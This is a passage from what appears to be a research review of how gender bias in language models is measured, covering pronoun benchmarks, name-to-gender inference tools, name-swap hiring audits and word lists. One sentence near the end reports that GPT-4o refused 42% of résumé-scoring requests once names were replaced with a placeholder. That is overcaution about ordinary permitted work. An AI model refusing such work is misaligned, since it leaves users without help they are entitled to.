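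Gautam and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model preferred when given the final sentence alone. They counted a later error as bias if the model returned to that pronoun, and as distraction if it repeated the taxpayer's pronoun. They left out cases where both would give the same pronoun. Bias and distraction together explained 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. Distraction was the main problem in models that write by predicting the next word, the type behind today's chatbots, and it rose to nearly 85% of their errors when there were more sentences about the taxpayer. Most of the misgendering in this test was therefore not stereotyping, so a developer would need to fix a different fault, although the person in the story is called by the wrong pronoun either way.

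Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the same causes inside ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. Their basic technique was to run a model on two texts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other and see whether the chosen pronoun changed. They considered the influence of the pronoun given for the person, the most recent pronoun in the text and the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation. A formula that combined all three predicted the models' choices closely, scoring between 0.915 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

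Leaving both the most recent pronoun and the stereotype out of the formula reduced the match most in nearly every model. Leaving out the pronoun given for the person, which should matter, often made no difference. But the scale is lenient, since a formula with the stereotype alone still scored at least 0.87 for every model, so the scores give only a rough ranking of the three influences. Trinley and colleagues also excluded neopronouns, because models usually split them into several tokens, so the results may not apply to neopronouns.

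RUFF also has a loophole, because the correct pronoun is always the first one in the text. A program that copied the first pronoun would score 100%, so low scores on RUFF are more informative than high ones.

Gautam compared six open models with versions that had been trained further on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests included GAP, WinoPron, MISGENDERED and RUFF. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, but most models were still only slightly better than chance on the tests where chance can be calculated. Some of the gain came from following instructions better. The only model that already had instruction training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, became worse on MISGENDERED and on the one-person version of RUFF. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so their scores do not contradict the near-perfect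 results of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on an easier test.

### From filling blanks to writing

RUFF compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a few fixed options. Chatbot users get free text, which can differ from what those probabilities suggest. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) converts MISGENDERED and RUFF into writing tasks. It also turns models' continuations from TANGO, a dataset in which models continue a text about a person, into blanks to fill. It tests six open models on both versions of each dataset.

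The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". For MISGENDERED, the correlation between the methods was close to zero for every model and pronoun, partly because many results were lopsided. If a model gets almost everything right, the two methods will often agree by chance and there is little variation to correlate. For TANGO, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. Its blanks came from sentences the model had written itself, whereas the model would be unlikely to write a MISGENDERED template.

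Two of the researchers also read 2,400 generated texts and found problems that the automatic check had missed. The check covers only the first pronoun a model writes, so it misses later mistakes and counts a correct "he" for another character as misgendering. Models often repeated a name or occupation instead of using a pronoun. One Llama model did this especially with "xe", though it used other pronouns correctly. The check doesn't count this as misgendering, but people who use "xe" are still treated differently. Some models wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl" even when given "he/him/his" as Elizabeth's pronouns. Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a system in the way people will use it.

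The scoring method may explain much of the gap between Tang and colleagues' results and those of the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, also from 2025. In GIFI's pronoun test, 22 models continue texts that use one of 11 pronoun sets, eight of them neopronouns. The score is the share of pronouns in the continuation that belong to the same set. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.75, and GPT-4o had 0.73, though both filled about 97% of Tang and colleagues' blanks correctly. A continuation that introduces another character with a different pronoun lowers the score even if it misgenders no one. A continuation without pronouns also lowers it, and almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's had none.

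GIFI converts these accuracies into a fairness score,

GDR = 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ is a model's average accuracy over the 11 sets and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies between them. The formula rewards evenness more than accuracy. A model that was right 20% of the time with every set would get a perfect 1. One that was right 95% of the time with "he", "she" and "they" and 65% of the time with each neopronoun would get about 0.85, although it serves every group better. The average accuracy is the more useful figure.

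The full index is the mean of seven such scores, which measure different things. One tests for unequal performance by comparing accuracy on mathematics problems that differ only in the pronoun. Most models were about equally accurate with every set of pronouns. Two others measure stereotyped associations in how models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor". No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" for 72% of the workers and "he" for 26%.

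These last two scores are highest when a model uses every pronoun set except "they" equally often. The remaining sets are "he", "she" and eight neopronouns, so a model with a perfect score would use neopronouns for 80% of people. A model that divided its pronouns equally between "he" and "she" would score 0.60. A low score can therefore mean that a model stereotypes occupations or just that it writes ordinary English, and an average of seven scores doesn't distinguish between the two.

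### Bias without a pronoun to change

Nearly all of these tests are about people identified by an occupation or a first name. Winogender and RUFF don't examine how models treat the other participants, such as the customer or the taxpayer. A system could pass all of these tests and still describe mothers and fathers differently, or give women worse advice.

The tests also need a pronoun in the text. *ProText* (2026) includes texts without one. Its 640 short texts, written by 100 people, refer to someone by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship, and use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text once as journalism and once as humour. The models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of the texts that used "he" or "she". When a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models commonly added a gendered pronoun that followed stereotype, such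 as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she".

Some of these cases are debatable. *ProText* counted an error when GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a "Mrs. Thompson", but "Mrs." is itself a feminine cue. Others are clearer. One text says that Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman. In another, a first-person writer strays into a national park while hunting. GPT-4o turned the writer into a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden. The original contains a "she", but it refers to the warden, so changing it would not have tested which gender GPT-4o assigned to the hunter.

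## Turning first names into gender labels

Author lists, newspaper bylines and social media accounts often contain names but no pronouns. Researchers who compare women and men in such data often infer gender from first names.

### From birth records to a label

The method starts from reference data that link names to a sex or gender, such as US birth or census records. For each name, software calculates the share of people with that name who are recorded as female. A threshold then turns that share into a label. According to *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023), most tools use 50% by default, so everyone gets the label that is more common for their name. Some researchers require 90% or more for either label and leave everyone else unlabelled.

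Suppose a study includes 1,000 people with the same first name, 600 women and 400 men. With a 50% threshold, the software labels all 1,000 as women and makes 400 errors. The errors are systematic because they all mislabel men as women. They also make women and men look more alike than they are. If the women have published four papers each and the men six, the people labelled "women" average 4.8 papers rather than four.

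With a 90% threshold, the software labels none of the 1,000. This avoids mislabeling them but excludes them from the study. The exclusion causes selection bias if people with ambiguous names differ from everyone else, for example because many come from the same country. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes both problems and finds neither choice safe.

Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and coverage with 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their own gender. NamSor, a commercial tool, labelled every runner and mislabelled 4.8% of them. Keeping only labels with at least 90% confidence cut the error rate to 1.1% but left about 21% of the runners without a label. The tools were less confident about Asian names, so a strict threshold disproportionately removes Asian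 people.

A strict threshold can also make an estimate less accurate. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, estimated the share of men in a dataset of NLP researchers, which was 72.7% according to existing labels. Using every name their software could label, they got 73.2%. Using only common names that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time, they got 74.5%, because 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had such names.

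Strict thresholds are still in use. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), a study of 465,707 scientists, used a 90% threshold and left about a quarter of them unlabelled. The unlabelled share varied by country, field and cohort. Women made up between 20.6% and 20.9% of the labelled scientists at this threshold and at two others that labelled even fewer people. This consistency is reassuring about the labelled scientists, but it isn't evidence about the quarter who had no label at any of the three thresholds.

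### Error rates against people's own answers

Many tests of these tools compare their labels with guesses that other people made from photos or web pages. Lockhart and colleagues instead asked people directly. They wrote to 139,882 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 took part. The two most accurate gender tools, R's gender package and Genderize, were wrong about 4.4% and 4.6% of the people they labelled. (Gautam and colleagues cite an overall range of 4.6% to 86% for the gender and race tools in this survey. In the original, 86% is the accuracy of the best race tool, so its error rate was 14%.)

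The low average conceals large differences between groups. The table gives error rates for Genderize, the most popular of the tools.

| Group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Men who had changed their first name | 1% |
| Women who had changed their first name | 9% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Transgender people who had changed their first name | 69% |
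| Non-binary people | 100% |

Genderize mislabeled women 3.5 times as often as men. Its error rate for non-binary people is 100% because it offers only two labels. The two-label limit also accounts for most of its errors about transgender people, since 92% of those it mislabeled were also non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

Name changes cause further problems. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one, from which a tool can infer little about gender. Older publications may also carry a name that the author no longer uses. Gautam and colleagues report that published gender labels for NLP authors misgender some transgender researchers and list them under their former names.

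Only 14% of the authors answered the survey, so the 4.6% figure may not apply to other populations. Lockhart and colleagues consider the rates for particular groups more reliable. The large differences between groups remained when they raised the threshold to 99%.

Better tuning can nearly eliminate errors for women and men without reducing errors for non-binary people. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) used survey answers to set its thresholds and had people judge photos when a name was unclear. Among 811 respondents, the procedure mislabelled two men, no women and all 15 non-binary scholars. The people who judged photos had marked three of the 15 as non-binary, but the software had already labelled those three from their names.

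Van Buskirk and colleagues give a starker example of how accuracy can mislead. Their software draws on 36 public datasets, but a few people in their three test samples had names that appear in none of the datasets. The researchers tried labelling all of these people male. This matched the existing labels up to 77.5% of the time, because most of the people were men, but it mislabelled every woman. When a name gives no information about gender, guessing the larger group is the most accurate strategy, so a developer who aims only for accuracy has a reason to use it.

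This result covers only 71 to 293 of the people in each sample. It still matters for studies that pay to have every name labeled, because NamSor correctly labeled 72% to 77% of the same people, and the guess was right about as often.

### Country, period and script

The same first name can be strongly associated with men in one country and with women in another. "Andrea" and "Nicola" are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. "Jean" is typically a man's name in France and a woman's name in the United States.

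Adding a person's country has helped less than one might expect. Van Buskirk and colleagues inferred a likely country from each full name and found no consistent improvement. In the marathon data, adding nationality reduced the total error of one tool, Gender API, from 8.7% to 7.5% and made almost no difference to NamSor. Researchers who study authors often know only where someone works, which would suggest the wrong gender for an Italian Andrea at an American university.

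The gender associated with a name can also change over time. In the United States, "Leslie" went from mostly male to mostly female during the twentieth century. Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, therefore estimate a name's gender from records of the period under study. Van Buskirk and colleagues expect a tool without such information to assign the wrong gender to about 42% of people called Leslie.

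Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet often carry no gender association, partly because different names end up with the same spelling. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟, a masculine name, and 张薇, a feminine one. Both become "Zhang Wei", so no tool can recover the difference from those letters.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested whether language models do better on such names. They drew 10,000 romanised given names from records of about 30 million shareholders in Chinese companies and deliberately included many ambiguous ones. A tool that always assigned each name its more common gender would be right about only 79.7% of bearers, averaged over the names. This limit comes from the names, so it applies equally to stronger models.

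| Tool | Names labelled | Labels that match the name's more common gender | Matching labels as a share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 6.2% |
| R's gender package | 3.8% | 56.5% | 2.1% |

The language models look more accurate partly because they answered "Unknown" for difficult names. On the 735 names that both Claude Haiku and Genderize labelled, each matched the more common gender 85.4% of the time. On the names that both Gemini and Genderize labelled, Gemini's advantage was smaller but remained, at 87.7% to 80.9%. Claude Haiku labelled only about a tenth of the mostly female names as female, so a study that relied on it would lose nearly all Chinese women.

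Pipal and colleagues showed the effect of missing labels in a related task, inferring the race of voters in North Carolina. Claude Haiku left a disproportionate number of older Black voters unlabelled. Partly for this reason, its labels overstated the age gap between white and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years.

### Identity and perception

All these error rates are relevant if researchers want to know how people identify. Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer this from names. For example, they say that counting NLP papers by people named Madeleine and Marius is not a trustworthy way to measure the representation of women and men unless someone asks those people how they identify. They accept studies of how people perceive names, and of whether a model associates "Marius" with "he". They call it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about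 gender bias from invented people whom researchers assume to be exclusively female.

Lockhart and colleagues make a similar distinction. They approve of using names in a study of whether academic journals treat authors with East Asian names differently from authors with British ones, because the study was about reactions to names.

A single study can use names as a proxy for both gender identity and perceived gender. Gautam and colleagues discuss Saif Mohammad's 2020 analysis of NLP publishing, which used names to study who writes papers and who gets cited. Authorship concerns the writer's own gender identity, while citation may depend on how other researchers perceive the writer's gender, though those who know the writer personally don't need to guess from the name.

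Studying perception avoids the most serious objection to name-based labels. If a recruiter treats a non-binary applicant called Mary as a woman, "perceived as a woman" is a correct label for a study of that recruiter's behaviour.

Birth records don't measure what readers infer from a name. Even if 60% of a name's bearers are women, the share of readers who picture a woman may be different, so researchers need to test the name on readers from the relevant country and period. "Andrea", for example, will give different results in Rome and Berlin. Gautam and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that treating a name as exclusively female reinforces the belief that names reveal gender, even when the person is invented. Such harm would not make the measurement less accurate.

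*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of citations, avoids some of these problems by studying the names themselves. It measures how gendered a first name is as a continuous share, so it needs no threshold and does not automatically assign the name's gender to the person who has it. The share is still based on how often women and men have the name, which only approximates what readers perceive.

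Names generated by a language model don't belong to real people who could be misgendered. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) looked for stereotypes in such names and labelled them with Genderize and NamSor. The tools gave different labels to 13.2% of Persian names and 3.5% of English ones, and the researchers used Iran's official name register to resolve the Persian cases. The register is a reasonable guide to Iranian convention, but a model may associate a rare name with a different gender.

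### Guidelines and the case for using names anyway

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, proposed four guidelines: researchers should state what they mean by gender, use it as a variable only if their question requires it, explain how they assigned people to categories, and respect the difficulties people may have when asked to state their gender. Larson also asked researchers to publish their code if they assign labels automatically. In a name-based study, readers would also need to know the reference data, the threshold for assigning a label, and how the researchers handled unlabelled people.

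Larson calls people's own answers about their gender the "gold standard" but makes an exception for studies of perception, such as whether a teacher treats girls and boys differently. A reviewer worried that the guideline to avoid using gender would discourage researchers from checking systems for bias. Larson replied that the guideline permits using gender in such checks because it is necessary there.

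Many researchers defend name-based labels on practical grounds, because a historian of science cannot survey every author in a century of journals. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agree that asking people is best but conclude that automated inference is "unavoidable" in large historical studies. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) makes a similar argument for statistics about whole research communities. However, a 2019 paper that Santamaría and Mihaljević wrote with two colleagues concluded that gender-inclusive studies of authorship would be possible only if they did not use names or photos as proxies. Lockhart and colleagues quote that conclusion with approval.

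Studies of news coverage have the same problem. Gautam and colleagues describe a 2021 system that recognises more than two genders but gets its labels from name services that use only two. Its developers correct the mistakes by hand, typically for famous non-binary people, which does not help those who are less well known.

The practical defence is strongest when a study needs only the total number of women, because it can then count each of the 1,000 people in the earlier example as 0.6 of a woman instead of labelling individuals. This gives the correct total of 600, but only if the people in the study resemble those in the reference data. Suppose the name is 60% female in a population with equal numbers of women and men, but the field under study is 20% women. If people with the name are as likely to enter the field as others of their gender, only about 27% of the people with that name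 in the field will be women.

Villar (2023) argues that methods which guess gender one name at a time systematically overestimate the share of whichever gender is in the minority. Other errors can outweigh this effect. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, women were the minority, but the tools undercounted them because they misclassified women as men more often than the reverse.

An error of a few percentage points may be tolerable in an estimate of women's overall share of authors, especially where most names are strongly gendered. Comparisons between China and Europe are much harder to defend because the error rates differ greatly between the two. Researchers who study living people can check the tool's labels, and Lockhart and colleagues recommend surveying part of the population to measure the size and direction of the error. Gautam and colleagues say nobody should take name-based results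 seriously without such a check. The check is usually impossible for authors who died long ago, although studies of them have the best excuse for using names.

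## Swapping names in tests of language models

In a name audit, researchers give a system cases that are identical except for the name and compare the outcomes. Since the people are invented, the relevant gender is the one the system associates with each name.

### From job advertisements to language models

The method comes from labour economics, where the best-known example is a study of racial discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names much more common among Black babies than white ones, or the reverse. They then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not identify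 as Black. Because they assigned names to résumés at random, only the names could explain a consistent difference in employers' responses. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% with Black names.

The experiment provides little evidence about gender. Nearly all the résumés for administrative jobs had women's names. For sales jobs, about 7.6% of résumés with women's names received a callback, compared with about 7.4% of those with men's names, a difference that was not statistically significant.

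Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on language models, using about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model read a posting and an applicant's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. In the gender test, each of 13 models judged 48,048 pairs of profiles, with a man's name on one profile and a woman's on the other.

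Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, said yes only to the man in 1,750 pairs and only to the woman in 827. The gap is

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92%,

so men's success rate was 1.92 percentage points higher. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. The smallest of these gaps is not statistically significant after a correction for testing 13 models, and it would be trivial in practice even if it were real. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a single model represents the earlier period.

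A Japanese audit also found that models favoured women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 anonymised résumés into the standard Japanese format and tested each with 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore names and gender barely reduced the gap. Removing the names nearly eliminated it, but that was almost guaranteed because the two versions of each résumé were then identical.

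The direction of the bias can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, separate questions about whether to hire an applicant and how much to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most recommended lower pay for women. Across industries, the pay gap was under three cents per dollar.

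### What else a name carries

A model may treat two names differently for reasons other than gender. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) gives ratings of 336 American first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender.

Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age. If an audit uses Dorothy and Betty for women and Tyler and Jayden for men, a model that prefers younger applicants will appear biased against women. Matching the names on average year of birth may not solve the problem, because Johfre also found that the age people associate with a name is often far from the average age of people who have it.

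Surveys of Americans in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found that names can also signal social class. The working paper on the early job experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003), considered this possibility by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. That is reassuring about those names and employers, but a language model might respond differently.

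In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) give each profile six names, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (white, Black and Hispanic). When they checked how the names came across, the intended race was clear, but impressions of social class varied with race. They therefore treat any difference in results between names as a response to everything the name suggests.

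A first name can signal age as well as gender, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If a hiring tool rejects Dorothy but accepts Jayden with the same résumé, Dorothy has a fair complaint whatever the reason. But a developer who wants to fix the tool needs to know whether it responded to gender, age or something else.

### Names and tokens

Names also differ in how many tokens they take up. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer name or spelling takes several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of "Emily", which can be one token, and "Emilee", which can become "Emi" and "lee".

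Men's names are more likely than women's to be single tokens, and white names more likely than others. A model might therefore treat women's names differently because of how the tokeniser splits them or how often they appeared in training data. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate these explanations. They sorted 686 American first names by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, with at most 30 names in each subgroup. They could then compare, for example, single-token white women's names with single-token white men's names.

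One test used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which changing a person's name should not change the best answer. Researchers inserted each name and recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle", for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers that contained "violent", or about 3.4%. Repeating this for hundreds of words gave each name a profile of error rates.

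If a model treats two groups of names alike, a name's profile should not reveal which group it belongs to. An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each group, then assigned every name to the group with the closer average. For BERT, an early language model, this method distinguished single-token names of white men from those of white women with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Gender therefore made a difference even when race and number of tokens were the same.

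The number of tokens also made a difference among names of the same race and gender, such as Black women's names with one token and with three. Accuracy was close to 100% in most comparisons, but single-token Asian men's and women's names were indistinguishable. An audit using those names might therefore find no gender bias simply because the model did not respond to their gender.

Even with these controls, part of the apparent effect of tokens could come from name frequency, because An and Rudinger did not define their subgroups by how common the names were. Results for two other early models were weaker. High accuracy shows that a model treats two groups differently, but not which group it treats worse.

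The imbalance in tokens has persisted in newer systems. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 12 tokenisers and 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations. At least one tokeniser kept 49.8% of the men's names whole, compared with 25.7% of the women's. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for a man's name as for a woman's.

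Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, frequency and length. Inside three models, the two kinds of name differed systematically in how strongly they were associated with favourable or unfavourable adjectives, for example in hiring and lending. This does not prove that the number of tokens causes the difference, because outsiders don't know how often each name appeared in the training data.

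An audit should match names on token count using the tokeniser of the model under test, because a list matched for one model may not be matched for another. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

### How models represent the gender of a name

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it associates a name with women or men. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, did this for 470 first names in four open models. They measured each name's position on a gender direction, a line from masculine to feminine that they computed from word pairs such as "he" and "she".

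The positions broadly followed the share of women among people with each name in US records, with a correlation of 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. Asking the models directly whether a person with the name was male or female gave higher correlations, 0.87 and 0.91. For these models, the gender of a name is a matter of degree, so an audit that treats names as simply male or female loses information.

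The surrounding text also affects how models gender a name. Calling Jody a nurse moved the name towards the feminine end of the scale, and calling Jody a comedian moved it towards the masculine end. In three of the four models, occupations influenced strongly gendered names less than ambiguous ones. This is a problem for audits that use "neutral" names as a baseline, because the same name may suggest a woman in one job and a man in another.

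An, Baumler and colleagues then tested whether names affected the models' answers by inserting each of the 470 names into biographies without names or gendered pronouns and asking for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's names. It correctly identified one writer of religious books for sports fans as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but answered "journalist" for Alejandra and Margarete. Because each biography has a correct answer, the test can detect whether a model is less accurate for some names, as well as whether it treats names differently.

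A name's position on the model's gender direction only partly predicted these errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, this position was only weakly correlated with the probability of the answer "nurse" (0.12), while accuracy on nurses rose with the share of women among people with the name (a correlation of 0.66). Measuring names inside a model therefore cannot replace testing its answers.

### Why recent audits disagree

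Two studies from autumn 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two names better fitted sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025." They collected 300,000 responses. The abstract mentions six models, but the paper lists only five, with 60,000 responses each, and is inconsistent about which versions they tested.

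Half of the comparisons paired a man's name with a woman's name from the same decade, which helps separate gender from age. All five models favoured women's names. Moving a man's name to the second position multiplied the odds of choosing the first name by 1.28 to 2.20, depending on the model. At 2.20, an even choice would become a split of about 69% to 31%.

Position had a much larger effect. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. The order was random, so it should not create a false preference for women's names on average. But other preferences are hard to detect in a model that nearly always picks the first name. The number of tokens in a name did not seem to affect the choice, but all the names were among the 500 most popular of their decade, so the study provides little evidence about rarer ones.

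In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer and mostly much larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, made yes-or-no decisions about them or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average even if the models had no bias.

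Only nine of the 36 comparisons are between women and men, one for each combination of the three settings and three answer formats. The other 27 compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones. The study's main test was also about race, as were the additional tests that put an upper limit on the size of any undetected bias. Its evidence of little or no gender bias is therefore weaker than a reader would conclude from the headline figure.

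Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that position mattered more. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb also found that the order of two résumés affected which one a model chose. They found little or no bias from names that signalled race, ethnicity or caste, but did not report a test of gender.

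The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differed. Bhetwal and colleagues gave the models almost no relevant information and made them choose, so even a faint association could decide the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models full applications and allowed ties. The models always tied four copies of the same application under different names. They also tied copies that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, and they usually described both kinds of request as bias tests. Comparing identical copies side by side therefore gave no evidence of a preference, and the ranking results come from applicants with different qualifications.

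A yes-or-no answer can also hide small effects. A name might make a model slightly less favorable to a strong applicant without changing its answer to "Should we interview this person?" A score could reveal the change, but only if the scale is fine enough. AgentFairBench, which supplied the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, includes a score from 0 to 100 for job applicants. In the hiring conditions where Morla and colleagues found a consistent difference between groups, white men's names scored lowest. The effect was less than a third of the usual variation between repeated runs, and it could reflect gender, race or both.

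The studies also differ in statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs per model, enough to detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 480 yes-or-no hiring decisions per model, based on 12 profiles. Even so, across the five models they could have detected a gap of about half a point between Black and white applicants. They would probably also have detected a gender gap of several points, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation. The models and applications also differed, and either could account for the rest.

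### Checking that an audit works

Collecting more responses does not make up for testing too few names, because ten thousand answers about Emily and Greg are still evidence about only two names. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each gender in each of four racial groups, so they could compare 20 women's names with 20 men's names.

They also repeated the analysis 40 times, leaving out one name each time. If a gap disappears without one particular name, it may have more to do with that name than with gender. For example, a model might associate the name with a celebrity. In their data, leaving out any one name changed the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

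When an audit finds no disparity, readers need to know whether it could have detected one. One way to check is to add a known difference to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of emergency patients. They recovered 0.48 of an added 0.50 and 0.19 of an added 0.25, but could not reliably distinguish added differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. This check tests only the statistical analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models recognized the gender of the names, so weak recognition remains a possible reason for their results.

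Researchers should also check that both groups received the same cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried different instructions on a smaller set of job applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the smaller set had accidentally matched the two groups with different applications. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

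### What name audits miss

Name audits can detect unequal treatment triggered by perceived gender. But most use common names with a clear gender, so their results may not apply to people with other names.

Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of Israeli population records in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of people but less than 3% of all names. An audit of popular names can therefore represent most of a population while testing few of its names. A model may also assign a gender to a name it has never seen. In *MacBehaviour*, Duan, Li and Cai (2024) gave three older models invented names, and the models inferred gender from sound, much as English speakers do. People tend to continue a sentence about "Corla" with "she" and one about "Corlak" with "he".

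Non-binary people are harder to include because no list of first names identifies them. An and Rudinger acknowledge that the names they use come from records of sex assigned at birth, which leave out names that people choose later. In the pronoun experiment from *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the models generally rated "they/them" applicants as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference between these applicants and men when choosing whom to hire. Because this test relies on stated pronouns, it cannot show how a model treats non-binary people when it is given only their names.

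An audit that compares only averages can also miss effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries by four models. The applicant's name hardly affected the facts in the summaries, but it did change the evaluative wording, mostly in unusually positive or negative summaries. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group.

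A model can also infer a person's gender from other parts of a text, such as a reference letter that uses "she" or a degree from a women's college. Name audits hold these details fixed or leave them out. An employer that removes names from applications would therefore pass any name audit, even if its model still treated women and men differently because of the remaining cues. Removing names can also lead to refusals. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

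## Word lists that stand for women and men

Words such as "mother" and "queen" have gender as part of their meaning, whereas a first name only suggests a gender. Researchers who want to know how a text or a model treats women in general often represent them with a set of such words, called a seed list. They mainly use seed lists to count how often the words appear in text that a model has written, or to measure how close the words are to others, such as "science" or "poetry", in a word embedding.

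### Counting listed words in generated text

*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna et al., 2021) gave early language models the openings of 23,679 sentences from English Wikipedia and examined how the models continued them. For openings about occupations, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", it counted words from two lists. The masculine list is "he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy, boys", and the feminine list has their nine counterparts. A text with more masculine than feminine words counts as male, one with more feminine words counts as female, and one with neither is neutral.

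The published counts imply that this rule assigned a gender to only about 5% of the texts. For science and technology, GPT-2 wrote 127 male texts and 17 female ones out of 4,153. The original Wikipedia sentences included 54 male and 6 female ones. GPT-2 mentioned each gender more often than Wikipedia did, but its ratio of male to female texts was slightly lower.

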